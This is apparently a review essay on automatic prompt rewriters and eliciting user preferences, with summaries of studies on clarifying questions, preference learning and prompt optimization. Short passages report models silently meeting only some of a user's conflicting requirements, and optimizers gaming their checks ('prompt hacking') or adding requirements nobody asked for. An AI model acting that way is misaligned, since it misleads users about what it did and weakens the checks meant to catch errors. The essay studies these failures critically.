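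In *UtilityMax Prompting*, Marom (2026) proposes writing the trade-off into the prompt as a formula. Marom's example is a trading program that must maximize profit at "a medium level of risk", which leaves the model to decide what "medium" means. With the proposed method, the model generates several candidate answers, estimates each part of the formula for each one, and returns the answer with the highest value.

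Marom tested this on film recommendations for 20 people, using their past ratings. The aim was to recommend films that each person would rate highly and that were both comedies and romances. For a film *a*, the formula multiplied the expected rating *S* by the probability that the film belonged to each genre:

$$O(a) = E[S \mid a] \times P(\text{comedy} \mid a) \times P(\text{romance} \mid a)$$

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of good recommendations rose from 41.8% with an ordinary prompt to 47.1% with the formula. It rose from 53.2% to 57.8% with GPT-5.4 and from 41.7% to 49.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stricter version of the ordinary prompt, which forbade films outside the two genres, did not consistently help.

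The formula may have helped simply by removing an ambiguity. As Marom describes them, the ordinary prompts mentioned "comedy and romance movies", which could mean some of each, but the test accepted only films that were both. Multiplying the probabilities makes this requirement clear, because a film with no chance of being a romance scores zero. A plain sentence asking for films that belong to both genres might have worked just as well, but Marom did not test one.

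Multiplying is also a decision about trade-offs, since it makes halving the chance that a film is a romance as bad as halving its expected rating. Marom made that decision for the test. The paper acknowledges that a designer has to choose what goes into the formula, and that leaving out something important makes the model pursue a proxy for the real goal. It leaves having a model construct the formula from an ordinary request for future work. A model could probably extract the three requirements from the founder's request for an update, but it would have to make up *a*, *b* and *c*.

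### What models do with contradictory instructions

*GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025), OpenAI's advice to developers, warns that contradictory or vague prompts can harm GPT-5's work more than other models' because GPT-5 spends reasoning trying to reconcile the instructions "rather than picking one instruction at random". OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* describes this problem as a side effect of following instructions better.

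The guide's example prompt, for an assistant that schedules medical appointments, contains two conflicts. The assistant must look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but in an emergency it must immediately tell the patient to call 911. It must also never schedule an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, but in urgent cases it must assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient.

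OpenAI repaired the emergency conflict by adding an exception that lets the assistant skip the lookup. Almost any clinic would agree with that exception, so a rewriter could safely have added it. The conflict over consent is harder to repair. OpenAI's new version has the assistant assign the slot after informing the patient, which is not the same as getting the patient's consent, though Kotha and colleagues present it as consistent with the consent rule. The new rule is a compromise between speed and consent, and some clinics would prefer a different one, such as holding the slot until the patient agrees.

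A model can do this kind of repair itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) gives the example of an event-planning assistant that is told to answer in three to six sentences but also to "err on the side of completeness". It is also told to avoid asking questions, but to stop and ask if it doesn't know the date, city or number of guests. The developer gives GPT-5.1 the prompt and a batch of conversations that went badly, and the model identifies the lines that caused the problems. In a second step, it proposes small edits that make the trade-offs explicit. In the sample result, simple questions get short answers, and only complex events get a detailed plan.

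This is a sensible repair, and the original prompt had hinted at it by asking for step-by-step plans for complex events, so the prompt is a good example of loose wording that a careful reader can resolve. The model also had ratings or comments on the failed conversations as evidence of what people disliked, and the developer got a list of the changes and could reject any of them. A rewriter that silently repairs the founder's request has no such evidence, and the founder has no chance to reject its changes.

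More recent models are more likely to stop when instructions conflict. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, unclear or conflicting guidance in an instruction file may cause GPT-6 Astra to pause, delaying the work. OpenAI advises developers to state which instructions take priority, and its sample wording puts the user's instructions above those in the file. That would settle a conflict between the founder and the company's style guide, but not one between two things the founder asked for in the same sentence.

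Stopping is at least better than continuing without mentioning the conflict. *ConInstruct* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting requirements, found that commercial models were good at detecting conflicts but often didn't tell the user and produced replies that met only some of the requirements. For the twelve projects, a model that did this would write an update that breaks one of the founder's three conditions without saying so.

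In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) measured how contradictions in task descriptions affect code generation. They had GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions in two standard sets of Python problems to make them incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers then checked that the new descriptions were natural and had the intended defect, and the team corrected those that failed. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all the tests on one set, HumanEval.

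| Description | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Incomplete | 45.1 | 61.1 |
| Ambiguous | 34.8 | 56.1 |
| Contradictory | 6.7 | 8.5 |

When GPT-4 was given contradictory descriptions, 95% of its programs still ran without an error, so a user who only checked that the program ran would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

The very low scores for contradictory tasks need careful reading because the researchers graded the programs with the tests for the original tasks. One altered description asks for the *n* smallest items in a dataset and then says to return only one item. A program that returns one item follows the later instruction but fails the tests. The score therefore measures how often a model ignored the new instruction, although the description gives no reason to ignore it.

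Some of the altered descriptions aren't contradictory. One original task was to swap the capital and small letters in a text. In the altered version, small letters become capitals and existing capitals stay as they are. This is an easy task but a different one, so a program that does it correctly fails the original tests. Models also got no credit for objecting to the description instead of writing a program.

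In a separate test, Larbi and colleagues asked the models to identify what was wrong with the defective descriptions. All but the two DeepSeek models were best at recognizing the contradictory ones, where the defect is visible in the text. But the models' explanations of the problem were nearly always unclear or irrelevant. These models are old, but Richter and Papadakis's more recent results on contradictory tasks suggest that newer models still confidently produce wrong programs.

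### When three people share a prompt

A group may have no clear preference even if each member does. Suppose the founder, Ada, has two partners, Ben and Cleo, and all three have to agree on how the letter to investors opens. It can start with the quarter's results, with its problems, or with a request for more funding. They rank these as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
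|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Results | Problems | Funding |
| Ben | Problems | Funding | Results |
| Cleo | Funding | Results | Problems |

Ada and Cleo prefer results to problems, Ada and Ben prefer problems to funding, and Ben and Cleo prefer funding to results. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, an effect that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever opening a rewriter chooses, two of the three partners would prefer the same alternative.

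The example shows that a rewriter can know everyone's ranking and still find no opening that a majority prefers to each of the others. Each opening has one first place, one second place and one third place, so no rule that treats all partners and all openings equally can select a single winner. More intelligence doesn't help, because the rewriter already has all the rankings.

It doesn't prove that rewriting for teams usually fails. One person can rank three options in six ways, so three people can combine their rankings in 216 ways. Only 12 of those produce a circle, or about 5.6% of cases if all rankings are equally likely. Many teams probably see fewer, because their members share goals. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that no circle occurs if an odd number of people judge the options on a single scale, such as from cautious to frank, and each prefers options closer to their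 own favourite.

The partners can still reach a decision when their preferences form a circle. Ben may hardly care about the opening, while Cleo cares a great deal. They might agree that Ada decides about investors, or talk it over and change their minds. A rewriter could suggest any of these solutions, but the partners would have to provide the extra information or accept the rule.

### Preferences that form along the way

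The founder who hasn't decided how frank to be about cash has a different problem. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic helped develop the view that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling one they already have. If so, how they are asked can affect their answer.

Their best-known evidence comes from a 1971 paper, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered students pairs of imaginary bets that were worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average values are

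$$0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95 \qquad\qquad 0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94$$

The students chose between a safer and a riskier bet in each of six pairs. Later they saw each bet separately and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask at least as much for it as for the riskier one. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

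The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear under better conditions, and set out to discredit it. In their 1979 experiment, some participants played for real money. In 69 of the 99 cases where those participants chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one.

A rewriter that tried to learn these people's preferences would get one ranking from their choices and the opposite from their prices. Similarly, a founder choosing between a frank paragraph and a reassuring one for the investor letter might pick the frank one, but give the reassuring one a higher mark when rating each separately. More data about the founder might not help, because some of it would come from choices and some from ratings.

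People may have stable preferences despite preference reversals. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found in 1990 that most reversals happened because people put too high a price on the riskier bet. People's choices may therefore reflect a real preference that the pricing task distorts. Plott himself later argued that people have stable underlying preferences but make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and discover what they want through practice and feedback.

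This serious objection fits the founder quite well. The founder may have cared for years about being honest with investors and protecting the staff's jobs. A rewriter that knew this could rule out a letter that hides the cash problem or causes panic. But many possible paragraphs lie between those two, and stable values need not determine which one the founder prefers. And if Plott is right that people discover their preferences through practice, the founder still needs that practice. Some philosophers would have the rewriter aim for what the founder would want after ideal reflection, but that is a different target from what the founder wants now.

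*Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Robert Taylor, 1968) draws on interviews with librarians and information specialists to describe four stages in the development of a question. It begins as a vague dissatisfaction that the person may not be able to put into words. It then becomes a conscious but rambling idea of what is missing, and after that a clear statement. Finally, the person adapts the question to what they think the library can provide, and this is the version the librarian hears. Taylor noted that people asking for information have to describe something they don't know. Their need can also change as they find new information.

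A prompt resembles Taylor's final stage because users word it in a way they expect to work with the assistant. A rewriter can expand the founder's nine words into what looks like the clear statement of Taylor's third stage, even if the founder never got that far. But many library users know exactly which book they want. Taylor's stages come from the experience of people who answer questions for a living, so we can't use them to estimate how often requests are unformed.

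More direct evidence comes from people working with language models. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool for checking a model's output. The model's task was to extract the names of things mentioned in 100 tweets. The tool suggested criteria for a good output, which the participants could edit and add to. They then marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool used the marks to select automatic checks.

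The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Two participants first required every item the model extracted to be a proper noun, and marked down any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. One participant, unsure whether names taken from hashtags should count, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

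One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output they didn't think was bad, because they wanted to be consistent with their earlier marks. A prompt optimizer that learned from those marks would follow a standard the participant no longer held. If users change their criteria when they see the outputs, the optimizer may return the best prompt for criteria they have abandoned.

Some of these changes have other explanations. The two participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may still have wanted every item to be a proper noun, but accepted that the model wasn't good enough. Most participants also worked on a task the researchers provided, and they might have had firmer views about their own products. They had little time too, since sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them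 to the particular outputs they saw. The study can't test that prediction because it had only nine participants and short sessions.

If people form their criteria partly by looking at outputs, the rewriter's choice of first draft can influence what they prefer. A founder who sees a frank paragraph about cash may decide that frankness is right, but might have preferred reassurance after seeing a reassuring paragraph. In both cases the founder would approve the draft, and the rewriter would appear to have predicted their preference. Showing two quite different drafts would reduce this influence but not remove it, because the rewriter would still have chosen both.

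### Handing over the decision

The founder doesn't have to resolve any of this to get a letter written. "I can't decide how frank to be about cash, so you choose" is a valid instruction that a capable model can follow. People often delegate decisions this way, as when they let a chef choose their meal.

Handing over a decision is different from having someone discover your preference. If the founder already prefers a frank letter, a rewriter that predicts a reassuring one is wrong. If the founder has no preference and lets the model choose, there is no preference for the model to get wrong. Its choice can still be bad, because it might mislead the investors or clash with something the founder does care about.

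Many people would gladly accept any reasonable choice, even on nontrivial matters. A busy founder might not mind which of several honest paragraphs about cash goes into the letter. For that founder, automatic rewriting can do everything its supporters hope for without discovering a preference. This willingness to accept any reasonable choice is one of the best arguments that people need to specify very little.

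But the rewriter still needs evidence that the founder has handed over the decision. It can reasonably treat silence about commas as permission to choose, but silence about the cash problem is less clear, because the founder might be indifferent, undecided, or unaware that there is a decision to make. People also tend to attach conditions when they hand over a decision, such as "be as frank as you like, but don't name the customer". The rewriter has to follow those conditions, and it can't assume there are none just because the founder sounds relaxed.

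Someone who sincerely says "anything is fine" may still object to the result. Suppose the founder tells the rewriter to keep the update to 100 words and cut anything necessary. The word limit now takes priority and the rewriter decides what to cut, so it can choose five projects and leave out the payments system. If the founder then objects to the omission, they either had a preference about it all along or formed one on reading the update. Either way, they now have to tell the rewriter.

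## Rewriters that ask the user or learn from the user's past

A rewriter can get information that the prompt lacks by asking the founder or by studying what the founder wrote and chose before. This added context raises the limit on how well a rewritten prompt can fit this founder. But questions take up the founder's time, and old letters may be a poor guide to a new one.

### When a question is worth asking

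Decision theorists measure the value of a question by how much the answer would improve the decision that follows it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to language models that have to choose between asking and acting. Let *b(w)* be the rewriter's estimate of the probability that the user has intent *w*, and let *U(w, a)* be how good output *a* would be for that user. Without asking, the best available output has an expected value of

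$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_w b(w)\,U(w,a)$$

Each possible answer *y* to a question *q* would change the probabilities to *b_y*. The value of the question is the average value of the best output after the answer, minus the value of the best output now:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The rewriter should ask the question if this is greater than *c*, the burden of the question on the user. It repeats the calculation after each answer and stops when no remaining question passes this test.

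Suppose the founder gains 10 points from a letter with the right opening, gains nothing from one with the wrong opening, and loses 1 point by answering a question. If the founder answers truthfully, asking always yields 10 − 1 = 9 points.

| Odds on the best guess | Value of guessing | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 7 | 9 | Ask |
| 90/10 | 9 | 9 | Either |
| 95/5 | 9.5 | 9 | Guess |

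The stakes matter as well as the odds. If the wrong opening would do enough damage to lose the founder 100 points, guessing at 95/5 would be worth only 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 points, and the rewriter should ask after all. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" doesn't account for the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight bookings and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking.

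The method depends on the model's estimates of the odds. A model that estimates 95/5 when the true odds are 70/30 will guess instead of asking, and its users will average 7 points when they could have had 9.

A question can also be informative but worthless, like asking whether to write "Q3" or "third quarter" when the founder would accept either.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example, in which a sweet factory plans its recipe using some out-of-date prices. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged. Correcting the price of maltose changes the recipe, so only the question about maltose is worth asking.

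Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks around this distinction. The model had to ask an operator for missing facts, such as a driver's early finishing time. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they did only slightly better than if they had asked indiscriminately. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. The test was stricter than many real conversations because the operator would not answer general questions such as "any other constraints?"

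### Asking first or correcting later

The founder usually reads the draft before sending it, and this changes the calculation. Suppose that correcting a wrong opening costs the founder 2 points. Guessing at 70/30 is then worth

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (10 - 2) = 9.4$$

which beats the 9 points from asking. A correction costs more than a question, but the founder has to make one only 30% of the time. In general, if the guess is right with probability *p* and a correction costs *k*, guessing first is better when (1 − *p*)*k* < *c*. At 70/30, that means any correction costing less than about 3.3 points.

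*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that makes this comparison. A language model lists several things the user might want, simulates the answer or correction each would lead to, and calculates whether asking or acting has the higher expected value. In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of a simulated user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit.

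This is good evidence for the defender's view that a founder can simply fix the draft. Corrections from real people also helped in the planning tasks, where the share of one model's plans that were impossible to carry out fell from 33% to 8% after up to two revisions. But someone has to notice the mistake before it does harm. A founder who has forgotten a confidentiality agreement won't correct a letter that names the customer, and the loss is far greater than 2 points if the correction comes after the letter has gone out.

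### Training a model to ask better questions

The October 2026 study *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask questions before it wrote a prompt for an image generator. The difficulty in training such a model is that nobody normally knows what a user left out. The researchers solved this by starting with complete descriptions and removing details themselves:

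1. Take a very detailed description of a photograph, written by a person, and have a language model split it into separate details. Each detail comes with a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the caution sign weathered?"
2. Hide between 1 and 15 of the details, favouring the important ones, and have a model rewrite the rest as a natural request.
3. Let the assistant question a simulated user, a language model that can see the full description but has instructions to answer only what the assistant asks. The assistant gets one question for each hidden detail.
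4. Have the assistant combine the request and the answers into a final prompt.
5. Have another model check how many of the hidden details the final prompt contains. That share is the reward.
6. Repeat this 32 times for the same request, and adjust the assistant so that it becomes more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average.

If *k* is the number of hidden details and *χᵢ(y)* is 1 when the final prompt *y* contains detail *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

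$$u_{\text{rec}}(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \chi_i(y)$$

The trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details on 78 new requests, compared with 27.7% for the untrained one. In both cases, a simulated user answered every question.

The trained assistant might have scored higher because it had learned to guess what these descriptions usually contain. To check, the researchers had both assistants write the final prompt without asking anything. The untrained assistant recovered 14.8% of the details and the trained one 13.6%, so almost all of the improvement came from the questions. (A second version, trained with simulated users who sometimes stopped answering, guessed slightly better, at 18.2%.) On this task, rewriting alone could supply roughly one missing detail in seven, at least with a small model.

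The researchers also checked whether the assistant was exploiting the simulated user with questions broad enough to draw out several details at once. This happened to some extent, since 31% of the answers contained two or more hidden details, but the simulated user almost never volunteered a detail on a subject the assistant hadn't raised. The trained assistant was worse at deciding when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked too few and recovered fewer hidden details.

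The researchers then ran a preregistered study, meaning they published their plan in advance. It covered 456 sessions with 76 people. In each session, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Each person did three sessions with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
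|---|---|---|
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The gain over an image made from the participant's own first prompt was nearly twice as large with the trained assistant, even though people answered fewer questions and finished sooner. They read and wrote more words, however, because the questions and answers were longer. The trained assistant had a clear advantage when people answered three to five questions but no significant one when they answered none or one, which again suggests that the advantage came from the questions.

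The participants could look at the photograph throughout, and their first prompts were typically 74 words long, yet the assistant still had plenty to ask about. This is a good argument for using questions to draw out things people know but forget to mention. It is weaker evidence about the founder, who has no photograph to consult. The gains in similarity are also small in absolute terms, and the study didn't measure whether people liked the images better.

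### Questions compared with written prompts

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested having a model ask people questions about matters where they had no target to copy, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). The 388 participants each worked on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. Some spent up to five minutes writing a prompt that described their views. Others spent the time answering questions from GPT-4, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about examples the model had made up. For the subject of articles, a few groups rated existing ones instead.

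Participants with the same subject then all judged the same new cases, and GPT-4 predicted each person's judgements from the prompt they had written or the answers they had given. Open-ended questions led to better predictions than written prompts for the articles and the email addresses, and about equally good predictions for the moral cases. Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so.

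For the email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written prompts than with no information. This could be chance, but Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in an earlier version of the paper, published under the same title. Some people wrote down rules they didn't hold. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but then accepted one ending in ".edu", so a rewriter that faithfully polished that prompt would have made a false rule clearer.

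The earlier version also measured how much people disagreed. The average uncertainty about a participant's answer to a test question was 0.77 bits, about the same as for 77/23 odds. That is close to the 70/30 invented for the founder's letter, though the researchers had picked subjects on which people differ. They also compared questions only with prompts that people wrote alone, not with prompts a model had rewritten, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference a silent rewriter would have removed.

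### Learning from the user's past

A rewriter can ask the founder fewer questions if it reads the founder's old letters. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) presents PROSE, a method that turns such samples into a written description of the user's preferences. The model first does a task that the user has already done, such as writing an email from the same notes. It compares its version with the user's, revises the description, and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into single preferences, such as "use emojis", checks each one against the user's other samples, and drops those that the samples don't support.

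The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0% is the quality of writing with no information about the user and 100% is the quality with the user's true preferences. PROSE reached 73%, compared with 40% for an earlier method called CIPHER. Putting the user's old samples in the prompt reached 84%, and combining them with PROSE's description reached 88%. The best way for the founder to use old letters may therefore be to attach them. But the description takes about a tenth of the space, and the founder can read and correct it.

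This test used simulated users, whose preferences the researchers deliberately made unlike a model's usual style, such as writing like an old radio broadcast. Real preferences may be subtler and harder to detect. Sixteen people compared some of the outputs and preferred the combined method to the samples alone 69% of the time, but they were judging whether the writing fitted the invented preferences.

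*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, which learns rules from a short conversation and reuses them. The model looks through some sample tasks, finds ways the options differ, and asks the user about those differences. It then turns the answers into rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". If its choices later go wrong unusually often, it can ask another question. It changes a rule only if the new version would have done at least as well on recent decisions.

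| Correct choices (%) | No information about the user | GATE | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50.3 | 64.0 | 83.3 |
| Putting away household objects | 28.0 | 33.8 | 47.8 |
| Fetching the preferred item | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.1 |

These results are averages over four models, again with simulated users. Some of CLIPR's lead over GATE may come from its extra chance to learn from mistakes. In a separate study, 30 people answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. CLIPR then made the right choice 84.0% of the time on familiar kinds of task, compared with 69.5% for GATE. Of the 30 people, 29 agreed that CLIPR's rules described them accurately.

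CLIPR did just as well in that study on unfamiliar tasks, at 87.3%, though it led GATE there by only two points. This is limited evidence that rules carry over to new situations, because Hyk and Saisubramanian designed the unfamiliar tasks to depend on the same seven preferences as the familiar ones, such as hot or cold drinks. In the founder's case, a rule like "open with the results", learned from four good quarters, doesn't cover whether to mention a lost customer, and the founder might not want to follow it at all in a bad quarter.

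PROSE's test avoided a similar difficulty by always telling the system which kind of writing it was handling. The simulated users had different preferences for different kinds, such as an email to a boss and an email to a relative. A rewriter with a folder of the founder's letters would have to infer that a letter about a cash shortage is a different kind of letter.

Users' preferences can also change. Hyk and Saisubramanian state that CLIPR assumes stable preferences and that its updates are meant to fix mistakes in the original rules. Its safeguard against bad updates could even block a correct one. Suppose the founder used to like long, cheerful letters and now wants short, plain ones. A rule asking for this would do badly on the decisions the founder approved before the change, so CLIPR might reject it until enough new decisions had built up. The same safeguard is useful when the user's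 answers are wrong. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, CLIPR accepted only 8 of the 33 rule changes that followed. But a system that relies on past decisions to catch bad answers can't easily distinguish a confused user from one whose preferences have changed.

### Letting the user check the prompt

A rewriter can also show the founder the new prompt before the solver sees it. *Query Understanding in the Age of Large Language Models* (Anand, Venktesh V and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for search engines. Given the query "dnr", the rewriter might offer a full sentence asking about a department of natural resources. A user who meant that can accept it, a hunter can edit it to ask about the rules on deer, and someone who isn't sure can ask for narrower versions. Someone who meant a do-not-resuscitate order can discard it and start again without first looking through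 useless results.

Anand and colleagues proposed this but did not test it with users. It should work well against unwanted additions. If the rewritten prompt asks for a confident tone, the founder can see that and delete it. It should work less well against omissions, because a prompt that doesn't mention the lost customer can look complete. A rewriter could reduce this problem by marking what it added and listing what it left open, as OpenAI's instructions for research prompts partly do.

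The value of checking the prompt also depends on the output. A one-page letter is as easy to read as its prompt, and the founder learns more from it, so there is little reason to check both. For a research report that takes an hour to produce, or an agent that will act on the company's accounts, reading the prompt first is much less trouble than discovering the mistake afterwards.

### Delegating the work but not the choice

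Someone who expects rewriters to make specification unnecessary can accept that some preferences can only come from the founder and still argue that this hardly matters in practice. A rewriter can do nearly all the work of writing a good prompt, which includes remembering what might be relevant, spotting gaps, thinking of the options and wording the prompt clearly. The founder only has to say "mention the customer, but not by name" and "be frank about the cash", which takes a few seconds.

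This reply is largely right about effort, and the evidence for it is good. People got better images after answering about three questions, found GATE's questions no harder than writing a prompt, and taught CLIPR usable rules with five answers. Accepting the reply means dropping the claim that users need to specify nothing, but few founders would care if the work shrank from an hour to a minute. The reply is weaker where people give poor answers.

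Careless answers quickly erase the benefit of asking. Suppose the founder skims the questions and answers correctly only 80% of the time. Asking then earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 points, the same as guessing at 70/30 odds. Below 80%, the rewriter would do better to guess.

Real people are also less forthcoming than simulated users. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions with 19 human operators. In 43% of the cases where the model proposed a wrong plan, the operator's reply left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The operators had been told to answer only specific questions, which may have made them more reserved than usual. The gap is still a reason to discount results from simulated users, including those for REVOIR and much of the evidence for CLIPR.

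Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. The founder may not remember whether the lost customer's contract had a confidentiality clause, and the rewriter couldn't distinguish a hurried guess from a fact. A good rewriter would make it easy to answer "I don't know", then either suggest asking the company's lawyer or leave the customer's name out. If the founder hasn't yet formed a preference, such as how frank to be about cash, a question may prompt them to think about it, but they still have to work it out themselves.

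These problems affect written prompts too. A careless founder would write a careless prompt, and one who had forgotten the contract wouldn't mention it. Steering is different because it comes from the questions. If the rewriter asks "Should the letter open with the results or the problems?", a founder who would have preferred to open with a request for funding may just pick one of the two.

Li and colleagues checked whether the questions in the GATE experiments steered people by comparing the later judgements of those who had answered questions with those of people who had written prompts. About the same share of each group said yes to each test question. This suggests that the questions did not push people in one general direction, but the comparison would miss changes that cancelled out across people, and the conversations lasted only five minutes.

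Open-ended questions probably steer people less, and training seems to encourage them. The trained image assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions than the untrained one, and people's answers were less hesitant. But their answers were also about 17 words longer, so users did more of the work of describing what they wanted. Dong and colleagues' method, by contrast, allows only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, because its calculation needs a fixed list of possible answers. Those questions are quick to answer, but the model decides which answers the founder can choose from.

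## The objective the rewriter itself follows

A rewriter needs a standard for what makes one prompt better than another before it can improve the founder's nine words. Somebody has to supply that standard, and if it omits something the founder cares about, improving the prompt by that standard won't bring it back. Choosing the standard is therefore also a specification task. Another model could choose it, but that model would need its own standard for choosing, and adding more models would not determine what the founder wants.

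In practice, the regress soon stops at a metric that somebody wrote, examples that somebody graded, or habits that a model learned in training. A model told only to improve a prompt relies on those habits, so it might add headings, a confident tone and a word of thanks to the founder's request. The argument proves only that the standard comes from somewhere. Whether the standard suits the founder depends on who set it and how.

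### Metrics, judges and comparisons

The standard a rewriter follows is easiest to see in an optimizer that uses a metric and labelled examples. People agree on the labels for arithmetic problems, but a metric that scored wrong answers the same as declined ones still led GEPA to a prompt that made the solver guess. For investor letters, the labels would be grades, and whoever assigned them would decide whether frankness about cash counts as a strength.

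A language model can take over the grading. Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026), in *TAPR*, trained small models to rewrite general instructions, such as "Summarize the text", for a larger solver. The reward for a rewritten prompt *p′* that leads to output *y* was

$$R = \alpha\,T(y, y^*) + \beta\,Q(p')$$

*T* measures how well the output matches a reference answer *y\** from the dataset, and *Q* measures the quality of the prompt itself. The two had equal weight. Language models judged both, except in arithmetic, where a program checked the final number.

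*Q* rewarded prompts that kept the original meaning and followed common advice on prompt writing. But a good prompt is only a means to a good output, and rewarding the means can backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example where a proxy objective slightly rewards reaching an intermediate goal, so the highest-scoring strategy is to stay there forever.

Nothing so drastic happened in training TAPR, and *Q* may even have helped. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 56.3% with the original instruction, 57.2% after training without *Q* and 59.2% after training with it. Each figure comes from a single training run and 1,000 questions, so the two-point difference could be due to chance. Savolainen and colleagues acknowledge that much of the rise in reward may come from prompts that the quality judge scored higher but that didn't improve the answers.

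The rewriters also added requirements. One turned "Summarize the text" into a request for a neutral summary for a general audience, no longer than a third of the original. Those requirements may suit a news article, but they weren't in the instruction. In another run, the rewriter replaced the instruction with a request for a family-friendly joke, and the solver wrote jokes instead of summarizing the articles.

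The judge's verdicts also depended on how the researchers asked for them. GPT-4o-mini gave news summaries an average score of 3.78 out of 5 when they were written from one trained rewriter's prompt, and 3.37 when they were written from the original instruction. But when it saw the two summaries side by side, it preferred the rewriter's only 46% of the time. It also had a strong bias towards whichever summary came second. The rewriter's won 18% of comparisons when it came first and 73% when second. The students whose choices between bets contradicted the prices they put on them were similarly inconsistent. A designer who relies on such a judge has to decide which of its verdicts to use.

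In *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), a model compares two outputs against criteria written in ordinary language and explains its choice. The optimizer then revises the prompt that produced the losing output. This removes the need for labelled examples, but the user still has to write the criteria.

On six of nine reasoning tasks, PrefPO did about as well without labels as with them. On a task about what pronouns refer to, its accuracy was 67.7% without labels and 81.8% with them, and extra unlabelled examples didn't help. Singhal and colleagues think the judge couldn't reliably identify the right output. A judge can replace labels when it can recognize a good answer. It could probably recognize a clear letter, but it has no way to determine whether this founder wants to mention the lost customer.

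The researchers also tested whether optimizers game their criteria, which they call prompt hacking. They used 148 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a word limit, that GPT-4o had failed to follow at least once in 20 attempts. They compared PrefPO with TextGrad, an earlier optimizer, and with PrefPO-Minimal, a version that tells the optimizer to change the prompt as little as possible.

| | Length compared with the original | Prompts flagged for gaming | Prompts that passed all 20 attempts |
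|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 1 | 12.8% | – |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 2.2 times | 31% | 75.7% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 times | 37% | 82.4% |
| TextGrad | 14.7 times | 86% | 84.5% |

A typical hack changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", which makes the check easier to pass but removes a choice the user had left open. One prompt asked for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with a particular sentence. TextGrad's rewrite of the prompt was 4,002 characters long and banned apostrophes, contractions, quotation marks, titles and accented letters. Anyone who wanted the two people to talk naturally would get a worse poem, and the check on the last line would not detect the difference.

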